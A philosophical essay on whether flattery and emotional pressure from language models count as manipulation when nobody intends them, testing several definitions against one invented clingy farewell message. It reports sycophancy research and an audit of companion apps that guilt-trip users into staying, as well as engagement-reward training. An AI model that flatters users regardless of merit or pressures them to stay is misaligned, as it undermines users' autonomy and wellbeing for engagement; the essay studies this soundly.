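# Whether Imitated Flattery and Pressure Without Intent Count as Manipulation

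## Flattery, pressure and models that imitate them

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that is neither reasoning with them nor forcing them. Flattery and guilt trips are common examples. Philosophers began to publish papers on the meaning of the word only in the 1970s, and they still have not agreed on a definition. In *An Elusive Concept*, the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, Cohen (2025) nevertheless finds it more or less uncontroversial that manipulative acts aim to influence someone in the direction the manipulator wants.

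Language models are computer programs that learn to continue text from a huge stock of mostly human writing, in which people flatter, sulk and plead with one another. A model can therefore produce a sentence that would count as manipulative from a person, although perhaps nobody chose it in order to move the reader. If manipulation requires an aim, the sentence may not be manipulative, however it affects the reader. If manipulation requires no aim, some other feature has to distinguish it from a sad song or a clumsy remark, which also move people. Philosophers disagree about how much of an aim is necessary, and some would accept recklessness or carelessness instead.

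In this dispute, intent means choosing an act in order to bring about a result. Flattery is praise given without regard to whether the person deserves it. Pressure is influence that attaches a bad consequence to refusing, such as guilt or a lost friendship, but stops short of coercion.

### From next-word prediction to chat models

The training of a language model begins with prediction. Developers gather a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that this token would get a higher probability another time. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, training tries to make this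 sum small:

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the tokens before it. Suppose a character in a novel says "Don't go, I'll be alone". The word "alone" adds about 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The sum has no term for the reader, or for whether the plea would make anyone stay.

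The model writes text by repeatedly drawing a token according to the predicted probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again. A model with only this training is called a base model.

A base model can still write characters who want things. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's blog, compare such a model to an author. In their example, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know. Marks and colleagues say it makes sense to speak of David's beliefs and goals, but it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the model. On this view, when a base model writes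 a clingy friend who wants someone to stay, the desire belongs to the character.

Most people interact only with chat models, which are base models trained further to answer users. A prompt alone can begin to make a base model behave like a chat model. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 prompt containing fourteen conversations in which an "Assistant" behaved helpfully. Given this prompt, a base model is likely to continue with another helpful answer. Developers then use post-training, which changes the model's parameters. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a paper on how stable the resulting character is, post-training may include practice on curated conversations, training against a written specification, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

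In RLHF, raters typically read several answers to the same question and mark the better ones. A separate reward model learns from these marks to score any answer. The chat model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model's parameters so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more frequent. Unlike next-word prediction, this process makes what the model writes depend on readers' reactions. If raters tend to like praise, the model can come to praise more often even though nobody at the company wanted it to flatter. An incentive is a feature of training, such as this one, by which influencing the user would raise the model's reward.

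The best-known result of this kind is sycophancy, a model's tendency to praise or agree with its user regardless of merit. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with human sycophancy. In the communication research the paper reviews, human flatterers praise strategically, to please someone's vanity and get something in return. The paper traces AI sycophancy to training data, optimisation objectives and design choices that favour agreement over accuracy. The contrast is useful, but defining flattery as strategic would rule out flattery by a model without aims before anyone had examined the case. Defining it as praise without regard to merit leaves open whether the flatterer has an aim.

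Du and colleagues also observe that AI sycophancy is mostly reactive, in that the user takes a position and the model agrees with it. A plea not to leave works against the user's stated intention to leave, so "pressure" describes it better than "sycophancy" does.

Imitation can shape what chat models write, as well as what base models write. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters that the model learned to write from human text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an experiment that supports their argument. Researchers trained a model further on only third-person stories about human characters, and patterns from the stories carried over to the assistant. A chat model's flattery may therefore come from its raters, from the people in its training text, or from both.

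### Three families of definition

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, substantially revised March 2026) surveys the definitions that philosophers have proposed. In its opening example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, she plans to do another, and his reasons have not changed her mind. He might now charm her, make her feel guilty, nag her, or let her know that he will sulk. One could reasonably call each of these manipulation, and a definition ought to explain why. Most definitions fall into three rough families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

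Some define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, which is attractive because manipulation is supposed to be the opposite of rational persuasion. Taken literally, this definition describes something like the subliminal advertisement of popular legend, which makes people buy a drink without any thought. Noggle objects that this is too narrow, since none of Irving's tactics stops Tonya from thinking. Defining manipulation as any influence other than argument is far too broad. Cohen gives the example of a candidate who dresses smartly for a job interview. The candidate's clothes influence the interviewer without giving a reason, and normally nobody calls that manipulative.

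Many philosophers count an influence as manipulative if it bypasses or subverts someone's reasoning, where subverting means engaging the reasoning and spoiling it. Cohen includes flattery under this formula, in the case of a speaker who flatters a man to soften his objection to a request. The compliment makes the man more likely to grant the request without giving him a reason to. A guilt trip is harder to classify. Its target does think about the guilt, so it doesn't bypass her reasoning, and whether it subverts her reasoning depends on whether she has cause to feel guilty. Noggle points out that if someone plans to do something seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative at all.

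Trickery accounts broaden the idea of deception to include causing any faulty state of mind, not only a false belief. In Noggle's 1996 version, beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to make another person fall short of these ideals. Flattery fits easily, because it leaves the listener with too high an opinion of herself, or at least with a false idea of what the speaker thinks of her. Guilt trips also fit when they produce more guilt than the situation warrants. Nagging and emotional blackmail do not fit. For example, a friend who truthfully says he will stop speaking to you if you refuse has put nothing false in your mind.

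Defenders of the trickery view disagree over what makes a belief or reason faulty. Noggle, in 1996, and Claudia Mills hold that the influencer must regard it as bad, while Jason Hanna holds that it need only be bad in fact. This rarely makes much difference between two people, because flatterers usually know when they are exaggerating. It matters more for text from a program, because Noggle's older version requires a speaker with an opinion about what the listener deserves, while anyone can apply Hanna's by checking the facts about the listener.

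On the pressure view, a manipulator makes refusing unpleasant. Its defenders place manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent that Noggle quotes, describe a physician who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is unconvinced and could refuse, but that would be awkward, so the patient takes the drug to stay on good terms. Guilt trips and nagging fit this view easily, but flattery does not, because a compliment by itself does not make refusing unpleasant, though a listener may fear losing the flatterer's good opinion.

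Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is sufficient for manipulation, and leave tactics such as flattery to some other account. Some also include an aim in their definition. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, for instance, require the manipulator to apply the pressure "in a deliberate and calculated way".

Defining manipulation as trickery handles flattery better, and defining it as pressure handles nagging better, so one can join the two definitions with an "or". Joel Rudinow did something close to this in 1978, defining manipulation as deception or playing on a person's weakness. The joined definition covers more cases but doesn't explain why one word should apply to two such different things. Noggle proposed in 2025 that both work by inducing a mistake. The tricked person adopts a faulty state of mind, and the pressured person gives in against her own better judgement.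 Cohen suspects that no definition will capture the concept. Someone judging a particular message therefore has to test it against several definitions and, where they disagree, find out which fact about the case causes the disagreement.

### Whether manipulation must stay hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give a version of the bypass idea that has particularly influenced writing about technology. *Online Manipulation* defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the target is not conscious of it, or if it undermines the assumptions that would normally let her notice it. The paper argues that such influence threatens the target's authorship of her decisions. If I know that you are trying to get me to do something, I can weigh that along with everything else, and the decision is still mine. If I do not know, your plan shapes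 my decision without my having any say, and when I find out I feel like a puppet.

Susser and colleagues illustrate this with a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one story, friends parade martinis in front of this person, who struggles with the temptation and gives in. Susser and colleagues say the friends have not manipulated anyone, because the temptation was in plain view. In the other, friends quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. They count this as manipulation, even though the decision is a better one. Their view has two further conditions. Somebody must intend the hiding, since people expect accidents and natural causes to affect them unawares but do not expect others to meddle with their decisions. The influence must also succeed, just as deceiving someone requires that they end up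 believing something false, while lying requires only a false assertion.

Open nagging is the obvious difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Noggle remarks that a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the influence nor the purpose. Guilt trips are often just as open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, retells a case devised by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York City, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels the trip. Barnhill calls this manipulation, even though nothing about it need be hidden from Janice.

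Susser and colleagues discuss Barnhill's open guilt trips and deny that they are manipulation. They argue that if the target cannot resist the guilt, she has been coerced, and if she can resist it but does not, she has been moved by bad reasons. These two options leave out cases like Janice's. She could have gone to New York, so Mike did not coerce her. But "moved by bad reasons" describes someone who accepts a poor argument, and Janice may think her father's argument poor and cancel anyway to be rid of the guilt. The pressure accounts are meant to cover such cases. The reply still points to a real difference between the two kinds of target. Janice knows why she stayed at home and can hold it against Mike, while the person who read the planted articles does not know what influenced them.

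Klenk has another objection, which does not rely on intuitions about Janice. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a customer's pride to sell a more expensive car. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, he manipulates a customer who misses the trick but not one who spots it, though he behaves identically with both. Klenk thinks this wrongly makes manipulation depend on the customer, and that it invites people to blame victims for not noticing. Defenders of the theory could require only attempted hiding, but Klenk reads Susser and colleagues as rejecting that change, and their condition of success supports his reading.

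Even flattery only loosely fits the view that manipulation must be hidden. A compliment usually loses its force once the listener sees its purpose, but Du and colleagues cite studies in which praise from a computer pleased people who recognised that it was insincere.

Dropping the view that manipulation must be hidden creates a problem, which Klenk sets out more fully than the view's other critics. Hiddenness clearly separated manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. Without it, a person who sees the influence seems to have no complaint if they go along willingly, and seems to be a victim of coercion if they go along unwillingly. Anyone who counts open guilt trips as manipulation needs another way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion.

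### One message from four sources

The following message is invented, and so is the occasion for it. Someone in an online chat types that it is time to go, and this reply appears:

"You're the only one who really gets me. If you leave now, I'll be alone again."

The opening sentence is flattery, at least if the speaker would say it to anyone. The other sentence is pressure, since it makes the reader responsible for someone's loneliness and so attaches guilt to leaving. The same words could come from four sources:

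- Case 1: a person types the message because he or she wants the listener to stay.
- Case 2: a base model writes it while continuing a transcript. A user has typed one friend's side of a conversation, and the model supplies the other friend's.
- Case 3: a chat model writes it. Its post-training included RLHF on users' ratings of its answers.
- Case 4: a companion app writes it. The company offers the model as a friend or partner, and has trained it on session length, so that replies which keep users talking become more frequent.

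The reader sees the same text in all four cases, so any difference in judgement has to come from the source or from the reader's situation, including what the reader knows about the source.

Case 1 specifies what the person wants but not whether they are sincere. A lonely person can say these words truthfully and still say them to keep someone there. The line in case 2 needs no explanation except that such a friend would be likely to write it at that point in such a conversation. In case 3, the ratings may have rewarded clinging warmth, or they may have had no effect on a habit the model picked up from human text, and nobody can tell which from the wording.

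Some apps on the market behave much like Case 4. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular companion apps. They had OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with the app. The researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, and two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one of six tactics for delaying the exit. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, used none of the tactics.

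The researchers classed 21% of the manipulative replies as "emotional neglect", in which the chatbot implies that it will be hurt if the user leaves. For a later experiment, they took an example from the apps that reads like a cruder version of the invented message: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

De Freitas and colleagues call such replies manipulative because of their wording and timing. They note that the apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, which gives companies a motive to keep people talking. They also take the absence of such replies from Flourish as support for the idea that design intent shapes what an app does. The audit examined replies, not how any company trained its model, and clingy replies can arise in other ways. On Character.ai, for instance, users create the characters and may well have written a needy one.

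In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe a system trained for engagement on the platform of Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app. They derived labels automatically from users' interactions, trained a reward model on them, and used it to discard low-scoring candidate replies before the user saw one. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the average conversation was up to 70% longer, which they translate into a rise of more than 30% in the share of users who came back.

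In that system the reward model filtered the language model's output but did not change the language model. Irvine and colleagues said their next aim was to train the language model further, and Case 4 assumes that a company has done so. Such training need not lead to guilt trips. Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps in the 2025 audit, and though the company may have changed its methods by then, a model rewarded for long conversations can evidently prolong them with jokes or cliffhangers as well as with pleading.

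Judging the four cases takes several steps, ordered so that each supplies something a later one needs. The first is to set out the definitions of manipulation that require intent, then those that don't, because they determine which facts about a source matter. The second is to test whether a model has anything that could properly be called intent, and the third is to trace whether imitation or reward produced the behaviour. The next step is to ask what harm the message does, whether that harm depends on intent, and who is legally responsible for it. The last is to choose a rule for the model, which can govern what training rewards or what the model says.

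## Applying the definitions that require intent

Philosophers who think manipulation requires intent disagree about what the manipulator must aim at and whether they must be aware of that aim. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* raises both questions about the trickery view. A manipulator might want the other person to reason badly, or might only want them to do a certain thing, for whatever reason. People may also pursue an aim without being conscious of it at the time. Depending on the answers, a speaker needs either a fairly elaborate plan or hardly any plan to count as manipulating someone.

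### What the speaker must have in mind

Claudia Mills proposed the strictest requirement in 1995. She describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones, or faulty arguments as sound (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A salesman who says that only one car is left, knowing that ten more are in the yard, fits this description. If he believes it is the last one, he is mistaken but not manipulating anyone.

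Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, objects that manipulators often give no reasons. He imagines Hansel and Gretel, who have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant. It is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks. Gretel already knew which food he preferred, so she learns nothing new from the sulking. Noggle's trickery definition covers Hansel because he hopes sympathy will make her give his preference more weight than he thinks it deserves.

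Noggle chose the speaker's standard to keep manipulation parallel to lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. He also argues that speakers can be sure only of their own view of what is appropriate for someone else. Under any other standard, people would often manipulate without knowing it, and it makes little sense to forbid what people cannot tell they are doing.

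As a result, the same conduct can be manipulative when one person does it and not when another does. Noggle counts it as moral persuasion when someone describes starving children in vivid detail because he thinks the listener gives them too little thought. It would be manipulation if the speaker were trying to produce more distress than he thought appropriate. A racist who sincerely tries to spread his fears does not manipulate either, although Noggle adds that he may be doing something worse than a racist who only pretends to have those fears.

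Klenk thinks this requirement is still too strict, because people who apply pressure often have no view about the other person's mental state. In one of his examples, Mark, a terrible cook, wants his wife to eat the lunch he has made, so he tells her that he will hurt himself unless she does. Noggle could reply that Mark is trying to alarm her more than a lunch warrants, but her alarm is appropriate if Mark really would hurt himself.

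Mark easily meets the requirement Marcia Baron set out in 2014. She requires "the aim of getting the other person to do what one wants", together with recklessness about how one does it. The speaker doesn't have to judge that his reasons are bad or that the guilt is excessive, as long as he doesn't concern himself with the question. Baron adds that he need not be aware of his aim.

Kate Manne, in the same 2014 collection, goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives when they pay her less attention than she thinks they should. In Manne's telling, the gifts seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend that. Her motive is to get more attention, but she would not give that as her reason. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. A philosopher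 who requires conscious intent can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives, but must then describe her behavior some other way.

### Children and people who manipulate by habit

Young children often behave in ways that adults call manipulative. A three-year-old might wail at bedtime that nobody loves her. She would meet Mills's requirement only if she knew that this was a poor reason for letting her stay up, and Noggle's only if she had a view about how worried her parents should be.

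In 1996 Noggle accepted that much of children's sulking is not manipulation. Children often believe that their pains matter more than other people's, he wrote, and accusing such a child of manipulation makes no more sense than accusing someone of lying when he says something false that he believes. In his later article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, he finds it counterintuitive for a theory to imply that children cannot manipulate people.

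The child comes closer to meeting Baron's requirement, because she certainly wants to stay up. Whether she is reckless depends on what the word means. In criminal law, recklessness usually means taking a risk that one knows about, and a three-year-old hardly knows that she may be frightening her parents unfairly. If it only means not caring how one gets one's way, she is reckless.

Habit causes a similar difficulty. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing whom Noggle cites, describes manipulation by some patients with personality disorders as frequent and integral to how they deal with others. Such a person may make people feel guilty several times a day without planning to on any one occasion. Klenk describes this sort of conduct in people who sulk, charm and pressure out of a need to get what they want. They can be very good at it without working out a scheme.

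Mills and Noggle have to exclude people who flatter or pressure others out of imitated habit, or assume that they plan without noticing it. Baron and Manne can include them as long as the habit still serves some wish. A man who sighs reproachfully whenever anyone leaves the room, with nothing to gain from it, may not meet even Manne's requirement.

Both tests support the looser requirements, but neither is a reason to drop the need for an aim, since the child wants to stay up and the patient usually wants something too. Even if people can manipulate without planning, it does not follow that a source with no wants can.

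### What the requirement explains

Intent separates manipulation from accident. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) describes Alice, who has begun to feel insecure about her own life after looking at photographs of her friends at parties. Her friend Brandon, unaware of this, sends her an invitation to a concert. Alice may accept out of insecurity and so decide badly, but it would be strange to accuse Brandon of manipulating her. Under a definition that considered only the effect on Alice, his invitation would count as manipulation.

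Baron makes a related point with an apology that *Online Manipulation: Charting the Field* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) reproduces. The speaker is sorry for having manipulated someone, but says they did not mean to and did not realise it was happening. This sounds odd because people who did not mean to manipulate anyone would normally deny having done so. Joan could truthfully say that she did not realise what she was doing, but on Baron's view she could still be wrong to say that she did not mean to.

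These examples show that a definition must exclude accidents, but not that it must require intent to do so, because Brandon also differs from a manipulator in other ways. For instance, his message would have been the same if Alice had been in a good mood.

Intent also helps to explain why manipulation is wrong. Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". He uses whatever moves the other person, and a bad reason may do that better than a good one. Massimo Renzo developed a similar idea in 2025, arguing that a manipulator exploits the other person's ability to act for reasons rather than disabling it, so that her own deliberation carries out his plan. Kant held that one must not treat people merely as means, and Renzo argues that manipulation treats them this way in a special sense, by using a person's capacity for choice against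 her.

Renzo applies this even to benevolent manipulation. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Although the friend is helping her reach her own goal, Renzo argues that the friend still imposes an end of his own, namely that she reach it.

This explanation works only if somebody has a goal that the target's reasoning can serve. Without such a goal, a message may mislead its reader or make her miserable, but nobody is using her. Sophie Gibert argues instead that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. Her account leaves open whether a message that nobody intended could also infringe such a right.

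### Verdicts on the four cases

It takes a separate test to tell whether a language model has intentions of its own. Setting that possibility aside, one can ask whether any person behind the invented message that pleads with its reader to stay meets each requirement.

| Requirement | Case 1: person | Case 2: base model | Case 3: chat model | Case 4: companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the reasons are bad | If insincere | No | No | If staff know about such replies and keep them |
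| Tries to produce a belief, desire or emotion that he or she thinks faulty | If the writer thinks the guilt undeserved | No | No | If staff want users to feel undue guilt |
| Wants the person to do something and is reckless about the means | Probably | No | Doubtful | Yes, unless the company took care over the means |
| Has a motive, perhaps an unconscious one | Yes | No | Doubtful | Yes |

In case 1, the writer wants the listener to stay. If he has sent the same line to two other people that evening, he knows it is untrue and meets every requirement. If he is really lonely, he is giving the listener a good reason to stay a little longer, so he does not meet Mills's requirement. Whether he meets Noggle's depends on how guilty he thinks the listener ought to feel. A writer who believes his friend owes him the evening resembles the sincere sulker. He meets Baron's requirement unless he has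 considered whether it was fair to put it like that.

A listener cannot see a speaker's beliefs or intentions. Noggle admits that one has to know a great deal about a speaker's beliefs to tell whether he is manipulating. He concludes that it is better to teach people to examine their own intentions than to set up a system of blame.

In case 2, the developers wanted accurate prediction, and the user asked for the next message in a conversation. Neither wanted the user to stay. Baron's requirement is not met, even though a base model takes no account of how its sentences affect anyone, because Baron counts recklessness only when it accompanies an aim, and there is no aim here.

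Case 3 is less clear because ratings have shaped the model. Graff considers who might intend the influence that a social media algorithm has on its users, and finds every candidate doubtful. Philosophers dispute whether a company can intend anything beyond what its members intend. The individual employees may not have foreseen the result, and the claim that an algorithm has intentions is very controversial.

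The developers in case 3 wanted users to rate the answers highly. Giving a rating is an act, so a developer who did not care how the model earned its ratings comes fairly close to Baron's description. But the message pressures its reader to stay, a goal nobody had given the model. The raters were only marking the answers they liked.

Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes a similar mismatch between aim and result in web design. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a page to see which works better. Software can run such tests and adopt the more effective version automatically. A designer who only wanted a good website may then end up with one that exploits its visitors.

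In case 4, the company explicitly aims to influence what users do, since it trains on session length. Graff's caution about evidence applies to the two strictest requirements. He discusses an attempt to infer that Google has a manipulative state of mind from its advice to app makers about maximising revenue, and replies that the advice does not mention any type of influence. Similarly, a decision to train on session length does not prove that anyone wanted users to feel guilty. Baron's requirement needs no such proof, because someone at the company chose the target, wanted users to stay, and did not restrict how training achieved this. If the company had also screened out pleading replies, it would not have been reckless, and a plea that got past the screening would be closer to an accident.

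### Whether the original authors' intent carries over

A further argument for calling the message in case 2 manipulative is that the intent of the people who wrote such lines may carry over with their words. The base model may have no aim, but it learned these lines from people who were trying to stop lovers and friends from leaving.

Under definitions that require intent, one person can plausibly manipulate another through a speaker who has no intent to manipulate. Suppose a con artist writes a telephone script in which a grandson begs for money, then hires someone who does not know the language to read it aloud from a phonetic transcription. The reader intends only to pronounce the sounds. If a grandmother sends money, the con artist has manipulated her. Jongepier and Klenk make a similar point about technology. If manipulation requires intent and a device has none, the device can only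 be an instrument of some human agent, and using it does not make the agent's conduct any less manipulative.

The con artist wrote for whoever answers the telephone, so his intent covers the grandmother even if he never thought of her. An author's intent can also cover people who read the text after his death. Someone who writes a chain letter threatening bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain means to frighten every later reader. Base models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. If one reproduced the chain letter, it would be reasonable to say that the letter's author had manipulated the reader.

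However, nobody wrote the message in case 2. Thousands of texts, written for different purposes, each changed the model's parameters a little. One person wrote a line like this to keep a boyfriend on the telephone, a novelist wrote another so that readers would see through the character, and an advice columnist quoted a third as a warning sign. Training the model to predict the next word has the same effect with all three texts. It makes such a line more probable at that point in such a conversation. If the message inherits the wish to hold on to a boyfriend, it ought equally to inherit the columnist's wish to warn people, because nothing in the training favours one over the other.

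The writers who wanted to keep someone from leaving had a particular person in mind, one evening long ago. They gain nothing if a stranger stays in a chat. On Renzo's account, manipulation is wrong because it uses a person's reasoning for somebody else's ends, and these writers have no end that the stranger's reasoning could serve.

People learn phrases by imitation too. A man who has picked up English from soap operas might tell a colleague at the end of the day that she is the only one who really gets him, thinking this is a friendly goodbye. If she is flattered and stays for a drink, no one would say that the scriptwriters manipulated her, even though they wrote the line for a character who was trying to seduce someone.

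A text can have many authors and still have intent behind it. A call centre's sales script may contain lines from hundreds of employees and still be a tool for making people buy, because the employees shared that purpose and the company uses the script for it. The people whose writing trained the base model shared no purpose. A developer could train a model only on swindlers' scripts in order to swindle people, and there would then be intent behind its messages, but the intent would be the developer's.

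The script comparison suits the companion app better, with the company as the con artist. The company did not write the words, so it resembles a con artist who uses a machine to test thousands of scripts and keep the ones that hold people on the line. Until he listens to a call, he does not know what reasons his victims are hearing, so he does not meet Mills's requirement. He does meet Baron's, because he wants people to stay on the line and does not care what keeps them there.

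The argument that appeals to the original writers is partly right. People tend to repeat what works. If pleas like this had never stopped anyone leaving, people would probably write them less often, and the base model would have had fewer to learn from. The message may therefore exist partly because similar ones persuaded earlier readers to stay. This explains why such words are common, but it doesn't give anyone an intention towards the current reader. Jessica Pepp and colleagues have proposed replacing intent with a condition of roughly this kind.

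## Applying the definitions that do without intent

Some philosophers define manipulation by what happens to the target, regardless of the influencer's intent. Under such a definition, a base model can manipulate people whether or not it wants anything. But it is hard to keep the definition from covering every accidental bad effect on a person.

### Definitions that look only at the influence

Allen Wood and Anne Barnhill each proposed a definition of this kind in 2014. Wood holds that manipulation influences people's choices by circumventing or subverting their rational decision-making, and that it disrupts ways of choosing they would endorse if they thought clearly about the matter. The reference to endorsement gives the target a test she can apply herself, by looking back with a clear head and asking whether she is content to have decided that way.

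Barnhill keeps Noggle's ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions but drops his requirement that the manipulator be trying to make someone fall short of them. In her definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation is directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions in a way that makes the person fall short of those ideals, in ways that are typically or probably against that person's own interest.

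Wood even speaks of "manipulation without a manipulator". His examples are the capitalist market and advertising as an institution. In his view, they encourage people to think only about their own lives and the near future, and to believe that they owe nothing to anyone beyond their families, without anyone having to plan this.

Suppose a reader receives the invented message and stays online for another hour because she feels guilty, losing an hour of sleep. If a program that is not lonely wrote the message, her guilt does not suit the situation. Under Barnhill's definition, the message manipulated her, whether it came from a base model, a chat model or a companion app. Wood's definition gives the same result if, on reflection, she would reject having stayed for that reason.

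Under both definitions, whether the message manipulates depends heavily on the reader. It does not manipulate someone who laughs and logs off. On Wood's definition it probably does not manipulate a user who is writing a sad story with the base model either, because she wants it to move her, as people at a play do. On Barnhill's definition, the person in case 1 does not manipulate the listener if he really is lonely and the listener ought to feel a little guilty, even if he picked his words coldly for their effect. Anyone who thinks of manipulation as something a manipulator does will find that hard to accept.

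A more common objection is that such definitions include too much. *Manipulative Machines* (Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, 2022) makes this objection with two examples. In one, Jane has avoided cracks in the pavement since she learned a childhood rhyme about breaking your mother's back. She mistakes a thin, straight streak of mud for a crack. The mud gives her a false belief, a pointless wish to avoid it and some needless fear, but saying that it manipulated her would only be a figure of speech.

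Definitions that do without intent can wrongly count people as manipulators, not just things like mud. Suppose Daniel has recently left a destructive relationship built on heavy drinking. While shopping, he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly feels longing and wants to buy alcohol. The stranger has directly influenced Daniel's desires for the worse but has not manipulated him.

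One could accept that mud and strangers manipulate people. Wood finds the concept of manipulation more interesting if it includes manipulation by circumstances, because circumstances can limit a person's reasoning just as another person's scheming can. Pepp and colleagues disagree, partly for a practical reason. People who want to prevent harmful influence can do little about chance resemblances, which are numerous, varied, and mostly affect one person once. They can do more about things that keep producing such influence.

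### The explanation condition

Pepp and colleagues therefore leave intent out of the definition and add a requirement about why the influencing behaviour occurs. Suppose a behaviour or feature of X influences Y in a certain way, where X and Y can be any two entities, such as people, animals, institutions or machines. It counts as manipulation only if it occurs in X partly because it tends to influence Y, or others relevantly like Y, in that way.

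This condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. Pepp and colleagues propose to combine it with a definition like Barnhill's or Wood's, which describes the kind of influence. The combination excludes the mud, because the reason it looks like a crack has nothing to do with how people react to cracks. It excludes the stranger in the shop in the same way.

The condition does cover people who manipulate others without meaning to, such as Manne's Joan, who gives extravagant gifts partly because they tend to make people feel guilty. It can also cover institutions, such as advertisers that repeat jingles partly because the repetition makes people buy things on a whim.

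Software that selects content for its effect on users also fits these definitions. Facebook's advertising algorithm shows a user an advertisement because she is likely to click on it, and she is likely to click because it is likely to influence what she wants. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post that summarises the argument, imagines an Instagram engineer who only wants to show people videos and advertisements that interest them. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and clicks, and ends up showing everyone extremist propaganda and advertisements for guns. Some viewers find the videos repulsive but cannot look away. The engineer never foresaw this, but the videos appear partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen to.

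### Whether imitation satisfies the condition

Unlike the Instagram algorithm, a base model has nothing in its training that measures how readers react, but it can still pick up the behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) discusses imitation of human data as a way AI systems may learn manipulative behaviour that their designers did not intend. Earlier pleas that succeeded probably also contributed to the base model's plea by helping to make such words common. The question is whether that indirect connection satisfies the explanation condition.

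Read literally, the condition is satisfied. It requires only a partial explanation and sets no limit on the number of steps. Effects on people relevantly like the present reader are enough, and the people who received the earlier pleas were as open to guilt as she is.

An anglerfish dangles a lure that looks like food, and smaller fish swim up to it. The anglerfish has a lure because ancestors with lures caught more prey and left more offspring, not because it developed one in response to how smaller fish behave. Pepp and colleagues allow that animals can manipulate, and if using an inherited lure can count as manipulation, perhaps making a copied plea can too.

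Anglerfish with useless lures tended to leave fewer descendants, so the lures that survive are mostly ones that worked. Training a base model, by contrast, copies pleas regardless of whether they worked or what their writers intended. A plea's success matters only as far as it influenced what people wrote, and nobody knows how much it did.

To make the difference more precise, let e stand for how well such pleas work on people, f for how often they appear in the training text, and p for the probability that the trained model gives them. For a base model, roughly,

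p = g(f),

where g stands for the training procedure. If the text stays the same, changing e changes nothing. Imagine two bodies of text with exactly the same words in them. In one, the pleas come from lovers who got their way. In the other, they come from grammar exercises. With the same starting point and settings, training produces the same model from both. If the condition is satisfied for one and not for the other, two identical models that send the same message to the same reader receive different verdicts. That isn't absurd, since a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. But it is an odd result for a condition that is supposed to help people find harmful influence and stop it.

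The literal reading also covers things that plainly do not manipulate anyone. Suppose the police print a leaflet containing the sentence "Grandma, I need the money today, don't tell Dad". They print it because swindlers often use it, and swindlers often use it because it works, so the sentence is on the leaflet partly because it tends to fool grandmothers. If a confused reader takes it for a real appeal and goes to the bank, the leaflet satisfies the condition and has influenced her in the way Barnhill describes, but it has not manipulated her.

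A stricter reading fits the purpose Pepp and colleagues give for the condition, which is to identify things whose manipulative features are "sustained by their effectiveness". Such a feature would become rarer if it stopped working, but once training ends, a base model keeps writing the plea at the same rate however readers react. On the other hand, Pepp and colleagues also want to include influence that is repeated and systematic, and a base model with a million users would plead with many of them.

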